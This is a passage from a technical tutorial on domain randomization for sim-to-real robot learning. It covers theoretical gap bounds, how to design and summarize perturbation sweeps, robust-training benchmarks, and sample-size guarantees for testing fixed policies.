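where $\xi$ is the list of parameter values, $P_\xi$ the dynamics they produce and $\nu$ the distribution they come from.

Any reinforcement learning algorithm can use domain randomization, since only the simulator changes. Aljalbout and colleagues list it among the most common ways to deal with the reality gap. Engineers usually calibrate the simulator against the real machine first, so that the randomization ranges are likely to cover the machine's parameters.

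### A good average and a bad floor

Suppose 95% of the simulated floors are dry and 5% are icy. A fast gait has a return of 100 on dry floors and 0 on ice, where the robot falls at once. A slow gait has a return of 90 on both. The averages are 95 and 90, so domain randomization selects the fast gait, while max-min training would select the slow one. The fast gait has the higher average whenever ice makes up less than 10% of the floors, so an engineer who sets the distribution for convenience also decides how much a fall on ice affects the choice of gait.

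A policy with memory can do better than either gait. It walks slowly for ten steps, long enough to detect whether the floor is slippery, and speeds up if it is dry. With $\gamma = 0.99$ its return is 99.0 on dry floors and 90 on ice, for an average of 98.6. A policy that reads only the robot's current position and speed can't do this, because friction is not among its inputs. For this reason many engineers train recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next.

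Memory doesn't help when identifying the environment sacrifices too much reward. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two actions. For episodes of 100 steps, the example needs 405 equally likely environments. The first action earns ½ per step in every environment. The second earns 1 in a single environment and less than ¼ in the other 404. Compared with always taking the first action, trying the second once loses more than 101 in total across those 404 environments and gains at most 50 in the exceptional one, so the policy with the best average reward never tries it. If the real system matches the exceptional environment, that policy earns 50 out of a possible 100.

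### Bounds on the sim-to-real gap

Chen and colleagues model the simulator as a set of $M$ equally likely environments, one of which is exactly the real one. They define the sim-to-real gap of a policy as

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = V^{*}_{\text{real}} - V^{\pi}_{\text{real}},$$

the return that the policy gives up, over $H$ undiscounted steps, compared with the best policy for the real environment. Unlike the performance gap, it can be large for a policy that does equally badly in simulation and in reality.

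The core of the proof assumes that some policy loses at most $C$ in each of the $M$ environments, compared with that environment's best policy. Its average loss is then at most $C$. Domain randomization finds the policy with the highest average return, so that policy's average loss is also at most $C$. Its $M$ losses therefore add up to at most $MC$, and since no loss can be negative, none exceeds $MC$.

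It is therefore enough to show that a policy with a small $C$ exists. If any two environments differ noticeably at some state and action, such a policy can visit those places, rule out the wrong candidates and then act optimally. Write $\beta$ for the smallest such difference (in L1 distance) and $S$ for the number of states. The gap is then at most of the order

$$\frac{D M^3 \log(MH)\log^2(SMH/\beta)}{\beta^4},$$

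which grows only logarithmically with the horizon. If some environments are nearly identical, the policy may never tell them apart, but it can still learn to act well. The bound becomes

$$D\sqrt{M^3 H\log(MH)},$$

so the loss per step shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{H}$. Chen and colleagues also show that for any policy there are sets with a gap of at least the order of $\sqrt{DMH}$. These results depend on memory. Without it, as with the earlier two-button machine, the loss can grow in proportion to $H$.

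$D$ is the diameter, the longest expected time a robot needs to get from one state to another by the quickest route. It is infinite if the robot can fall and not get up. Chen and colleagues show that the bounds need a finite diameter, using an example that amounts to ten one-way doors, only one of which leads to any reward. The rewarding door differs between the simulated environments, and the policy cannot tell in advance which one it is. Even a policy with memory therefore picks the wrong door nine times out of ten and cannot go back.

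The $\sqrt{H}$ bound is weak even with a small diameter. With diameter $D = 10$, $M = 10$ environments, and the unstated constant taken to be 1, the bound exceeds the largest possible return until $H$ reaches about 1.7 million steps, or more than nine hours at 50 steps a second. Ten values for each of just five physical parameters would give 100,000 environments, making $M^3$ equal to $10^{15}$.

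For parameters that vary continuously, Chen and colleagues replace $M$ with one over the probability of drawing an environment close to the real one, and assume that the policy's value changes smoothly near it. In the floor example, the policy that tests the floor loses at most 0.96 on any floor, and ice has a probability of 5%, so the policy with memory that does best on average loses at most $0.96/0.05 = 19.2$ on ice.

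The theorem's most important assumption is that the set contains the real environment. The proof bounds the real loss because that loss is one of the $M$ losses in the sum. If, for example, the real motor responds late and no simulated motor does, the real loss isn't in the sum and the theorem doesn't bound it. If the real system is only close to a simulated one, the simulation lemma can bound the difference in return. But for a fixed error per step, this bound approaches the whole return as $H$ grows, which removes the advantage of the $\sqrt{H}$ bound.

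Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, study how to choose the distribution from recordings of the real system. They fit a Gaussian distribution over the parameters that makes the recorded transitions as likely as possible. They prove that, with unlimited data, the fitted distribution shrinks to a single point at the true values. The proof still assumes that the simulator can match reality exactly and that no other setting explains the data equally well. Recordings made under one controller can violate the second condition. In the earlier scalar system, a stronger motor could offset an error in the coefficient, and no amount of data from that one controller would reveal the motor's extra strength or the error.

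### Average case and worst case in linear control

*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to design a controller when the dynamics are linear and the costs are quadratic. All three first estimate the dynamics from $N$ experiments. Certainty equivalence treats the estimate as the truth. Robust control builds a confidence region around the estimate and minimizes the largest gap, over the systems in that region, between the controller's cost and the cost of the best controller for that system. Domain randomization minimizes the average cost over a distribution of systems around the estimate.

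In this setting, failing to stabilize even 1% of the sampled systems makes the average cost infinite, whereas rare failures had little effect on the average in the icy floor example.

One of the paper's examples has the dynamics $x' = 1.05x + u$ plus noise of variance 1, and a cost of $x^2 + 1000u^2$ per step. If the estimated coefficient is 1.01, certainty equivalence gives $u = -0.042x$. The true closed loop is then $x' = 1.008x$, which is unstable. The other two methods assume the coefficient is between 0.96 and 1.06, and domain randomization uses a uniform distribution over that range. The table gives the long-run cost per step when the true coefficient is 1.05 and when it is 1.01, as estimated.

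| Method | Controller | Cost if the coefficient is 1.05 | Cost if it is 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | u = −0.042x | infinite | 44 |
| Domain randomization | u = −0.082x | 123 | 56 |
| Robust control | u = −0.088x | 117 | 58 |
| Best possible | depends on the coefficient | 112 | 44 |

The theory describes how the excess cost falls as data accumulate. Let $G$ be a matrix that measures how sharply the cost rises when the designer has the parameters slightly wrong, $F$ the Fisher information (how much one experiment reveals about each parameter) and $d$ the number of parameters. Up to constants, the leading terms are

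$$\frac{1}{N}\operatorname{tr}(GF^{-1}) \;\text{ for certainty equivalence and domain randomization,}\qquad \frac{d}{N}\left\|GF^{-1}\right\| \;\text{ for robust control.}$$

Earlier work showed that no method can improve on the trace by more than a constant factor. The term for robust control is never smaller than the trace, and can be up to $d$ times larger when only one combination of parameters affects the cost. Fujinami and colleagues suspect that robust control does perform worse, but they have proved only an upper bound for it.

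Domain randomization reaches the optimal rate only with a suitable sampling distribution. Its bound contains a term proportional to the variance of that distribution, and this term does not vanish if the randomization ranges stay fixed as $N$ grows. In the paper, the distribution is uniform over the confidence region, so its variance shrinks like $1/N$.

The bounds hold only after a minimum number of experiments, called the burn-in, which grows with the size of $P$, the matrix that gives the optimal cost. The sufficient number scales with $\|P\|^{10}$ for certainty equivalence and $\|P\|^{11}$ for domain randomization, with a further factor for the strength of the inputs. For robust control it scales with the larger of $\|P\|^4$ and $1/r^2$, where $r$ is roughly how far the parameters can vary while a controller designed for one system in the region still stabilizes the others. In the scalar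 example $r$ is 0.75, so a crude estimate is enough. Robust control can therefore need less data. Domain randomization has not been proved to share this advantage, since its proven burn-in is the longest of the three.

The experimental results were more favorable to domain randomization. On a slightly unstable system with three state variables, over 500 random seeds, both domain randomization and robust control stabilized the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. With more data, domain randomization improved faster than robust control and eventually matched certainty equivalence. On a simulated nonlinear pendulum, domain randomization again did better than certainty equivalence when data were scarce, but this comparison did not include robust control.

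These results assume that the controller with the lowest average cost can be found. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines whether gradient descent finds it. For a single linear system, every point where the gradient vanishes is a global optimum. Averaging over several systems can break this property, because their gradients may cancel without any of them being zero. The paper proves that gradient descent still reaches the global optimum of the average cost over the sampled systems if they are similar enough. The method also doesn't need an initial controller that stabilizes all of them. It starts with a discount factor low enough that the cost is finite even with no control, then raises the factor in stages.

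To count as "similar enough", systems can differ by at most $1/(500{,}000\,\operatorname{tr}(P)^{5.5})$, which is about $10^{-17}$ for the scalar example. Double-precision arithmetic can't distinguish two coefficients near 1.05 that are this close. The method worked with far larger differences in the numerical tests, which varied a pendulum's mass and length by 25% in either direction. The only failures the paper reports are for systems that no single controller could stabilize.

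The step from sampled systems to the whole distribution also has a weakness. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires the controller to be chosen independently of the samples, but the controller was optimized on them. The proof would need a bound that holds for all candidate controllers at once.

On a real rotary pendulum, the designer's estimates of mass and length were 0.05 and 0.2, while the true values were 0.024 and 0.129. The true values lay inside the ranges used for randomization, as the theory requires. The randomized controller kept the pendulum upright and its arm near the centre in nine of ten trials. Certainty equivalence also kept the pendulum upright nine times, but the arm always drifted too far.

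The same paper also tests an objective between the average and the worst case, the entropic risk

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{tJ}\right],$$

where $J$ is now the cost. It approaches the average as $t$ goes to 0 and the worst case as $t$ goes to infinity. In the floor example, count the cost as the shortfall from 100. The slow gait then costs 10 at any $t$. The fast gait costs 8.2 at $t = 0.01$ and 13.9 at $t = 0.02$, so somewhere in between the choice switches to the slow gait.

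### Penalizing disagreement

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, address tasks with a limit on a safety cost, such as the number of collisions. A policy can meet the limit on average in simulation and exceed it on the real robot. Their starting point is a Lipschitz bound like the earlier ones, averaged over the simulators:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_\xi\left[C_\xi(\pi)\right] + \frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_\xi\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[W(P_\xi, P_{\text{real}})\right].$$

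$C$ is the discounted safety cost, $L_C$ is the Lipschitz constant of its value function on the real system, and the states and actions come from running the policy in simulation. If training keeps the whole right-hand side below the limit, the real robot is safe.

Computing the Wasserstein distance $W$ requires real data, so SPiDR instead uses the variance of the next states predicted by several randomized simulators. At every step it adds $\lambda$ times this variance to the safety cost, which teaches the policy to avoid situations where the predictions differ. Eight simulators were enough in the tests, and the extra computing time was small.

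The guarantee holds if this penalty is at least as large as the term it replaces. To show that a suitable $\lambda$ exists, As and colleagues assume that the real dynamics are close to the mixture of simulated ones, that the states are bounded and that the predictions always have some minimum spread. The constants in the proof also depend on the number of states, which is infinite for a robot with continuous positions.

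Disagreement among the simulators can miss an error they all share. In the scalar system with a randomized coefficient, for example, the coefficient has no effect at $s = 0$, so every simulator predicts that a push of $u = 0.2$ gives a next state of exactly 0.2. If the real motor has half the simulated strength, the real next state is 0.1. Because the variance is zero, no value of $\lambda$ is large enough to account for this error. The minimum-spread assumption excludes this case.

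On a remote-controlled car and a four-legged Unitree Go1, SPiDR stayed within the safety limits, while plain domain randomization met them in simulation but clearly exceeded them on the real robots. The Go1 completed all its trials without falling. However, the recommended way to choose $\lambda$ is to start high and lower it during trials on the real robot until the cost is close to the limit, so only the first, most cautious policy runs without real data.

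### Contact and missing parameters

The linear results do not extend to walking or grasping, where the dynamics change abruptly at every contact. Even on the rotary pendulum, the linear controllers worked only within 20 degrees of upright, and a separate controller swung it up. Chen and colleagues allow nonlinear dynamics, but they assume that training finds the optimal policy with memory, which no one can guarantee for a neural network. Their smoothness condition also fails at thresholds like the gripper's weight limit.

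Wider ranges don't make up for a parameter that the simulator lacks. As and colleagues trained a simulated race car on a simple model and tested it on one with tyre forces and detailed motor dynamics. Widening the throttle range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make plain domain randomization safe, because no throttle setting reproduces a sliding tyre. SPiDR was the only method tested that met the safety limit, although the theory doesn't guarantee that SPiDR's penalty will be large enough for effects missing from all its simulators.

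*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) instead lets a policy that imitates an expert stop when its training data no longer determine what the expert would do. The guarantee then holds for arbitrary changes in dynamics, but it requires recordings of the expert in the new environment and covers only the costs before the stop. This last limit matters less for a car, which can often pull over, than for a walking robot, which may fall if it stops in mid-stride.

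## How to design and read a perturbation sweep

A perturbation sweep runs a fixed policy at many chosen settings of the environment's parameters and records the return at each one. It requires no Lipschitz constant or contraction metric, so it works for any policy that runs in a simulator, including the walking and grasping policies that the theory handles badly. The results apply directly only to the tested settings, so choosing those settings well is important.

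### Setting up the sweep

The first step is to freeze everything that affects the policy's actions, including the network's weights, the constants that scale its inputs and any noise it adds to its actions. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) leaves a trained policy's weights unchanged and improves its actions by planning at every step with deliberately pessimistic predictions. In that case, the planner's settings must stay fixed too. A policy with memory may adapt during an episode, but the tester should clear its memory before the next one.

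The next step is to choose the parameters and their ranges, ideally from measurements or specifications. If a robot weighs 12 kg on a scale accurate to 0.1 kg and may carry up to 3 kg, its total mass can be from 11.9 to 15.1 kg. It also helps to extend the sweep past that range until the policy fails. A policy that works at 15.1 kg but falls over at 15.2 kg has almost no margin, and a sweep that stops at 15.1 kg can't reveal this.

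As the earlier race-car test showed, a wide range doesn't make up for a poor simulator. The survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a four-legged robot for which randomizing the dynamics was not enough. The engineers first had to improve the motor simulation, and then randomized only the remaining uncertainty. The same order makes sense for tests. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends testing the nominal robot as well as settings held out from training, and varying delays and sensor conditions along with the physical parameters.

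The tester then decides whether a parameter stays fixed during an episode. A sweep over fixed parameters doesn't cover parameters that change during an episode, as the earlier two-state example showed. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022), simulated controllers balancing a pole on a cart could withstand larger forces when a push lasted two steps than when it continued.

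The number of combinations, or cells, limits how many parameters a full grid can include. Ten values for each of three parameters make 1,000 cells, or 20,000 episodes at 20 per cell. At 1,000 steps per episode and 200,000 simulated steps a second, roughly the speed of the handstand training described earlier, the sweep takes less than two minutes. With ten parameters, the grid has 10 billion cells and the sweep takes about 32 years. Testing only the lowest and highest value of each of the ten parameters takes 20,480 episodes but leaves all the values in between untested. Random sampling is more practical for this many parameters.

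A claim about a training method, rather than one policy, requires a sweep for each of several training seeds. Herremans and colleagues trained with five seeds and averaged 20 episodes per policy at each setting. They drew 95% confidence bands by bootstrapping, which means recomputing the average on random resamples of the data. Bootstrapped bands are usually too narrow with only five seeds. If scores are normally distributed across seeds, the standard t-interval is about 1.6 times as wide as the bootstrapped band.

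The final step is to report the whole curve with its intervals, both for individual policies and on average. Suppose one seed produces a policy that earns 0 with light loads and 100 with heavy ones, and another seed produces the reverse. The average curve is flat at 50, although each policy fails completely at one of the two loads. To measure a method's worst case, the tester should find each policy's worst cell and then average over seeds.

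### RRLS and Robust-Gymnasium

*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) provides a standard sweep for six simulated tasks, such as running on four legs or hopping on one. In each task, one to three masses or friction coefficients vary over a stated range. The software spaces the test values evenly and keeps them fixed during an episode. (A second kind of test applies forces to parts of the robot.) The table lists some of the ranges, and its last column gives each as a multiple of the nominal value.

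| Task | Parameter | Nominal | Range | Multiple of nominal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Torso mass | 0.33 | 0.1–3.0 | 0.30–9.1 |
| Ant | Front left leg mass | 0.04 | 0.01–3.0 | 0.25–75 |
| HalfCheetah | Friction | 0.4 | 0.1–4.0 | 0.25–10 |
| Hopper | Friction | 1.00 | 0.1–3.0 | 0.10–3.0 |
| Hopper | Torso mass | 3.53 | 0.1–3.0 | 0.03–0.85 |
| Walker | Torso mass | 3.53 | 0.1–5.0 | 0.03–1.4 |
| InvertedPendulum | Pole mass | 4.90 | 1.0–31.0 | 0.20–6.3 |

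These ranges are much wider than any plausible measurement error. At one extreme, a single leg of the ant weighs nine times as much as its nominal torso. A policy that fails there may still be suitable for any robot someone would build. The ranges are useful for comparing algorithms under severe changes, but an engineer with a particular robot needs different ones.

Hopper's torso mass has another problem, because the range of 0.1 to 3.0 leaves out the nominal value of 3.53. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* lists the same numbers. Both papers took their ranges from earlier experiments with an algorithm called M2TD3, which Tanabe, Sato and colleagues (2022) introduced in a paper on worst-case training for inaccurate models. Whether or not the range is a copied misprint, it affects the results in several ways:

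- Every tested torso is at least 15% lighter than the nominal one, so the sweep provides no evidence about a hopper that carries a load.
- A policy trained only in the nominal environment is outside its training conditions in every cell, while methods that train across the range have practised with the tested masses. Part of their advantage therefore comes from the choice of range.
- The grid has no nominal cell, so it can't show what share of its nominal return a policy keeps.

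A range of 1.8 to 5.3, about 50% either side of the nominal mass, would avoid all of this.

Hopper's torso mass and friction remain standard test parameters. Herremans and colleagues varied both in 2026, following a 2017 paper by Pinto and colleagues, so that readers would not suspect them of picking parameters that suited their method. They also varied joint damping and gear ratio on a simulated robot arm. Their planner reduced the loss of return in all of these sweeps. Using standard parameters protects against cherry-picking, but results on mass and friction provide little evidence about performance with a delayed motor.

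Robust-Gymnasium, the benchmark from Gu and colleagues, covers many more kinds of change. Its eleven families of tasks range from simple games to humanoids and teams of robots. A tester can add random noise, let an adversary choose the disturbance, or alter the robot's surroundings or body (for instance, by lengthening a torso from 0.3 to 0.5). The changes can occur at every step, once per episode or at other intervals.

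Gu and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observations or actions of a running robot. PPO's return dropped quickly, especially when training had not included the noise. OMPO, an algorithm designed for changing dynamics, also did much worse when gravity and wind varied, or when the lengths of the robot's torso and foot varied.

The OMPO results measure how well the algorithm learns in a changing environment, because the changes were present during training as well as testing. They are not perturbation sweeps of a frozen policy. Gu and colleagues call this in-training evaluation, and the benchmark also supports post-training evaluation, where the changes begin only after training. A reader who wants to know how a frozen policy performs under dynamics it wasn't trained on needs post-training results.

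### Summaries that disagree

Papers often reduce a sweep to one number, and which policy ranks best can depend on the number chosen. Suppose a robot carries loads of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 kg, and its nominal load is 0. A fast policy earns returns of 100, 98, 95, 80 and 10. A careful policy earns 75, 75, 74, 72 and 70. A third policy stands still and earns 20 at every load.

| Summary | Fast | Careful | Motionless |
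|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over the grid | 76.6 | 73.2 | 20 |
| Worst cell | 10 | 70 | 20 |
| Lower tail (mean of the two worst cells) | 45 | 71 | 20 |
| Share of nominal return kept at 8 kg | 10% | 93% | 100% |
| Point of failure (first load with a return below 50) | 8 kg | none found | 0 kg |

The fast policy has the highest mean return, the careful policy has the highest return in its worst cell, and the motionless policy keeps the largest share of its nominal return. A paper that reports the share of return kept should therefore also report the nominal return.

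The mean also depends on the range. If the sweep includes a load of 10 kg, where the fast policy earns 0 and the careful one 68, the means become 63.8 and 72.3, which reverses their order. The mean over an evenly spaced grid also gives every load equal weight. If the robot rarely carries more than 4 kg, a mean weighted by how often each load occurs is more relevant.

The lower tail is a compromise between the mean and the worst cell. *Fast and Robust* (2025) reports it alongside the mean as conditional value at risk (CVaR), and tests a simulated lunar lander inside and outside the training range. The point of failure is easy to compare with a specification, but finding it requires a definition of failure and a range wide enough to include that point.

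Zouitine and colleagues' results include a case where the mean and the worst cell rank two methods differently. They compared domain randomization with M2TD3, which trains against the parameter values that a learned value function predicts to be most harmful. Both methods build on TD3 and were trained for five million steps with ten seeds. Three parameters varied in each task.

| Task | Mean, randomization | Mean, M2TD3 | Worst, randomization | Worst, M2TD3 |
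|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 7,501 | 5,577 | 20 | 2,323 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,170 | 4,001 | 2,211 | 2,032 |
| Hopper | 1,688 | 1,193 | 245 | 274 |
| HumanoidStandup | 110,940 | 109,598 | 64,887 | 71,901 |
| Walker | 4,611 | 4,311 | 1,318 | 2,214 |

On Ant, domain randomization has a higher mean and M2TD3 has a better worst cell, and both differences are large compared with the variation between seeds. Domain randomization has the higher mean on all five tasks, although the differences on HumanoidStandup and Walker could be due to chance. M2TD3 has the better worst cell on four tasks, but only the difference on Ant is clear. The difference on Walker is less than two standard errors.

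Worst-case scores are comparable only if every policy faces the same conditions. Zouitine and colleagues also tested two other adversarially trained policies, each against the adversary from its own training. On Ant, NR-MDP, whose adversary interferes with the robot's actions, scored 5,580, and RARL, whose adversary applies forces to the robot, scored 2,900. The order reversed on the common grid, where NR-MDP scored −745 in its worst cell and RARL scored 960. NR-MDP's higher score against its own adversary does not show that it is more robust, because the two policies faced different kinds of disturbance.

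An average per step can hide failure. In Glossop's tests, a run lasted up to 250 steps but ended early if the pole fell, and the score was the average cost over the steps completed. SAC sometimes scored better under large disturbances because it failed quickly. Suppose one run has an average cost of 0.2 per step and ends in a fall at step 20, while another averages 0.3 and lasts all 250 steps. The first run scores better even though the pole fell. Assigning the maximum cost to every missing step would fix this.

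### What a grid proves

A policy's worst case over a range of settings is at least as bad as the worst cell in the grid. If the average return at one setting is 20, the lowest average return over the range can't be above 20. This conclusion requires enough episodes to measure that cell well, but no assumption about smoothness.

Sampling error makes the worst cell look worse than it is, because the tester picks the lowest of many noisy averages. Suppose a policy has the same true return in all 1,000 cells, and its episode returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20. The lowest average will be about 14 points below the true value with 20 episodes per cell, and about 29 points below with five. To correct this, the tester can run the worst cell again with new episodes and report only the new results.

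The worst cell may also lie at the edge of the grid. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* lists worst settings for HumanoidStandup that all fit a grid with ten values per parameter that stops one step short of the top of the range. The grid ends at 14.41 for the torso mass and 7.21 for the foot mass, but their ranges extend to 16.0 and 8.0. For the policy at the start of the search, the worst setting was the highest grid value of both masses, so the untested corner beyond it could be worse.

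A statement about settings between cells requires a limit on how fast performance can change. Suppose the cost changes by at most $L$ per unit of the parameter, and two neighbouring cells a distance $h$ apart have costs $C_1$ and $C_2$. A setting at distance $a$ from the first cell costs at most $C_1 + La$, and also at most $C_2 + L(h-a)$. The smaller of these limits is never above their average, so

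$$C \le \frac{C_1 + C_2 + Lh}{2}.$$

In the scalar example, the costs at $\delta = 0$ and $0.05$ are 9.2 and 16.8, and the steepest slope between them is 280, so the formula gives a limit of 20.0 on the cost throughout that interval. Between $\delta = 0.05$ and $0.10$, the steepest slope is 9,900 and the limit is 306, about three times the true maximum of 100. The grid can't provide a safe value for $L$, because the slope between the cells at 0 and 0.05 is only 153, and using that as $L$ would understate the steepest slope by almost half.

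Just past $\delta = 0.10$, the scalar example has a cliff, but a sweep from −0.05 to 0.05 shows no sign of it. Even a sweep that reaches the cliff can miss its height if the episodes are short:

| δ | Cost over 200 steps | Cost over 1,000 steps | Cost with no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 0.05 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| 0.10 | 87 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.11 | 198 | 952 | 10,000 |
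| 0.12 | 616 | 1.75 million | infinite |

After 200 steps, the results at 0.11 and 0.12 look like poor performance rather than instability. Running a few cells five times as long, or checking whether the state is still growing at the end, would distinguish the two.

Glossop also found that return dropped abruptly once a controller could no longer hold the pole up. Under a sustained disturbance to the actions, PPO maintained its return until the disturbance exceeded 5 newtons, while the other controllers' returns dropped at much smaller disturbances.

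A coarse grid is therefore best as a first pass. Where the return drops sharply between two cells, the tester can try the midpoint, keep the half that contains the drop and repeat. Ten repetitions narrow a gap of 0.05 to about 0.00005. This locates the point of failure if there is only one in the gap. For the chaotic walking policies described earlier, the return may rise and fall several times between neighbouring cells, and repeated halving would find only one of these changes.

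### Parameters that interact

Many papers vary one parameter at a time and keep the others at their nominal values. This keeps the sweep small, since ten values of each of ten parameters make only 100 cells, but it misses changes that are harmful only in combination.

Suppose the scalar system's motor delivers a fraction $m$ of the commanded force, so the closed loop is $s' = (1.1 + \delta - 0.2m)s$. At full motor force ($m = 1$), raising $\delta$ from 0 to 0.05 increases the cost from 9.2 to 16.8. With $\delta = 0$, weakening the motor to $m = 0.75$ also increases the cost to 16.8. Adding both increases to the original cost would give 24.4. But when both changes occur at once, the state stops shrinking and the cost is 100.

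Parameters can also compensate for each other, as when a motor 25% stronger than normal offset a coefficient error of 0.05. A sweep that always raises motor strength and the coefficient together would make the policy look perfectly robust.

Herremans and colleagues therefore varied pairs of parameters together as well as separately. When a full grid is too large, a tester can run one-parameter sweeps first, then build a joint grid from the few parameters that matter most. This approach can still miss a parameter that has no effect on its own but a large effect in combination with others.

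Some combinations on a joint grid are physically impossible. A heavier torso normally has more rotational inertia, so raising the mass without changing the inertia may simulate a robot that could not be built. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* warns that training on implausible combinations can teach a policy the wrong behavior. In a test, such a combination can become the worst cell and determine the result of the comparison.

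### Keeping tuning separate from testing

If an engineer tries several versions of a method on the test grid and reports the best, the reported score will be too high. If ten versions are equally good and their grid means have independent errors with a standard error of 5, the best will score about 7.7 points above its true value on average. Herremans and colleagues tuned their planner by hand until it gained no more robustness. If they measured robustness at the settings used in the final sweep, the reported improvement is probably somewhat too large.

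A cleaner design uses one group of settings for training, another for tuning and a third only for the final test. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019) kept training and test settings separate on nine tasks. For each task, they trained robust policies using three variants of the environment and tested them on three unseen variants.

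The distance between the training and test environments still affects the result. Mankowitz and colleagues trained a robust policy on pendulum lengths of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres, then changed the longest to 1.3, 1.4 or 2.0 metres and tested at 1.5 to 1.7 metres. The robust policy did better as the third training length approached the test lengths. The ordinary policy, which trained at a single nominal length, also did better when that length was closer to the test lengths. A robust method's advantage over an ordinary policy therefore depends partly on which nominal environment the experimenter chooses.

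In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) trained three algorithms on 18 tasks with five widths of domain randomization, from none to very wide. They tested every policy on the same two groups of settings, one near the nominal dynamics and one further away. The shifted settings lie outside the narrow training range, partly inside the moderate one and entirely inside the two widest. Testing on the shifted settings therefore measures extrapolation for some policies and performance on familiar conditions for others.

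Randomization could help all three algorithms, but none had a consistent advantage, and the effect of the randomization range's width depended on the task and test settings. Wider ranges can hurt performance by making the policy too cautious on the nominal robot, because it learns behaviour that is safe for every simulated robot.

### Robust training or domain randomization?

Of these comparisons between worst-case training and domain randomization, the one by Mankowitz and colleagues is the most favourable to worst-case training. On the pole-balancing and pendulum tasks, both methods trained on the same three variants, and the policies from worst-case training did clearly better on unseen variants. But the test pendulums were longer than any in training, which favours a method that concentrates on the most difficult training variant, if that variant is the longest.

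The results from Zouitine and colleagues are less one-sided. Domain randomization had the better means, and M2TD3 had a clearly better worst cell in only one case. In the paper that introduced M2TD3, domain randomization also sometimes had the better worst case, on tasks where performance varied little across the range. The paper's suggested explanation is that max-min training is a harder optimization problem. In Glossop's pole-balancing tests, ordinary PPO was the most robust method overall, ahead of two methods that trained against adversaries.

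The choice of base algorithm can matter more than the robust training. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* introduces IWOCS, which repeatedly searches for the worst environment and trains a separate policy for it. On a scale of worst-case performance where TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1, the better version of IWOCS averages 2.04 over eleven tasks. Without the two Hopper tasks, the average is 1.22.

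IWOCS builds on SAC and M2TD3 builds on TD3, so some of IWOCS's improvement over M2TD3 on Hopper may come from SAC. On the two-parameter Hopper task, ordinary SAC, trained only in the nominal environment, has a worst-case score of 14 in the paper's units, compared with 5.3 for M2TD3 and about 33 for IWOCS. On the three-parameter Hopper task, ordinary SAC scores 5.8 and M2TD3 scores 2.8. Ordinary SAC does worse than M2TD3 on the Ant, HalfCheetah, HumanoidStandup and Walker tasks.

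The same method can rank differently in different papers. In the results that *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* takes from the original M2TD3 experiments, M2TD3 has a lower mean than ordinary TD3 on the three-parameter Ant and Hopper tasks. Zouitine and colleagues found that M2TD3 had the higher mean on both tasks, using the same listed parameter ranges and number of training steps.

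Methods are hard to tune equally because they have different hyperparameters. Domain randomization depends on its ranges, while adversarial training depends on how strong the adversary is and how fast it learns. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), an adversary that learns faster than the policy can produce overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training. Zouitine and colleagues used the same network design throughout, but ran M2TD3 with its original code and batches of 100 samples, and TD3 with batches of 256. A fairer comparison would give each method the same number of tuning runs on the same set of dynamics, then test the chosen versions once on new dynamics.

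The broadest recent comparison, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), tested 17 algorithms under 273 kinds and strengths of perturbation, including delays. Robust methods did better than standard ones on average, but both deteriorated markedly as the perturbations grew. The kind of change a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well. An engineer who expects a change in mass therefore can't assume that a method designed for changed dynamics is the best choice, and should include a standard policy and a domain-randomized one in the sweep.

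## Turning simulated trials into probability guarantees

Random sampling avoids testing the huge number of cells in a full grid and can also show how often the policy is likely to fail. The tester chooses a probability distribution over the parameters, draws test environments from it independently, and runs the fixed policy in each. The results support a guarantee, with a known chance of being wrong, about further draws from the same distribution.

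### The lowest of 59 returns

If a tester draws 59 environments and records the policy's return in each, the tester can be 95% confident that at most 5% of further draws would give a return below the lowest one recorded. With 299 draws, the 5% becomes 1%.

To prove this, consider the environments with the lowest 5% of returns. If any of the 59 draws falls in this group, so does the lowest recorded return, and at most 5% of environments can do worse. The claim can be wrong only if every draw misses the group, which has probability $0.95^{59} = 0.0485$. For a share $\varepsilon$ of environments and a permitted error probability $\alpha$, the number of draws $N$ must satisfy

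$$(1-\varepsilon)^N \le \alpha, \qquad\text{or}\qquad N \ge \frac{\ln\alpha}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

This formula doesn't depend on the number of parameters, because each environment contributes a single return and the proof uses only the order of the returns. So 59 draws are enough even with ten uncertain parameters, whereas a grid with ten values of each has 10 billion cells. The proof also doesn't require the return to vary smoothly with the parameters, so it covers grippers that suddenly drop their load and walking robots with chaotic motion.

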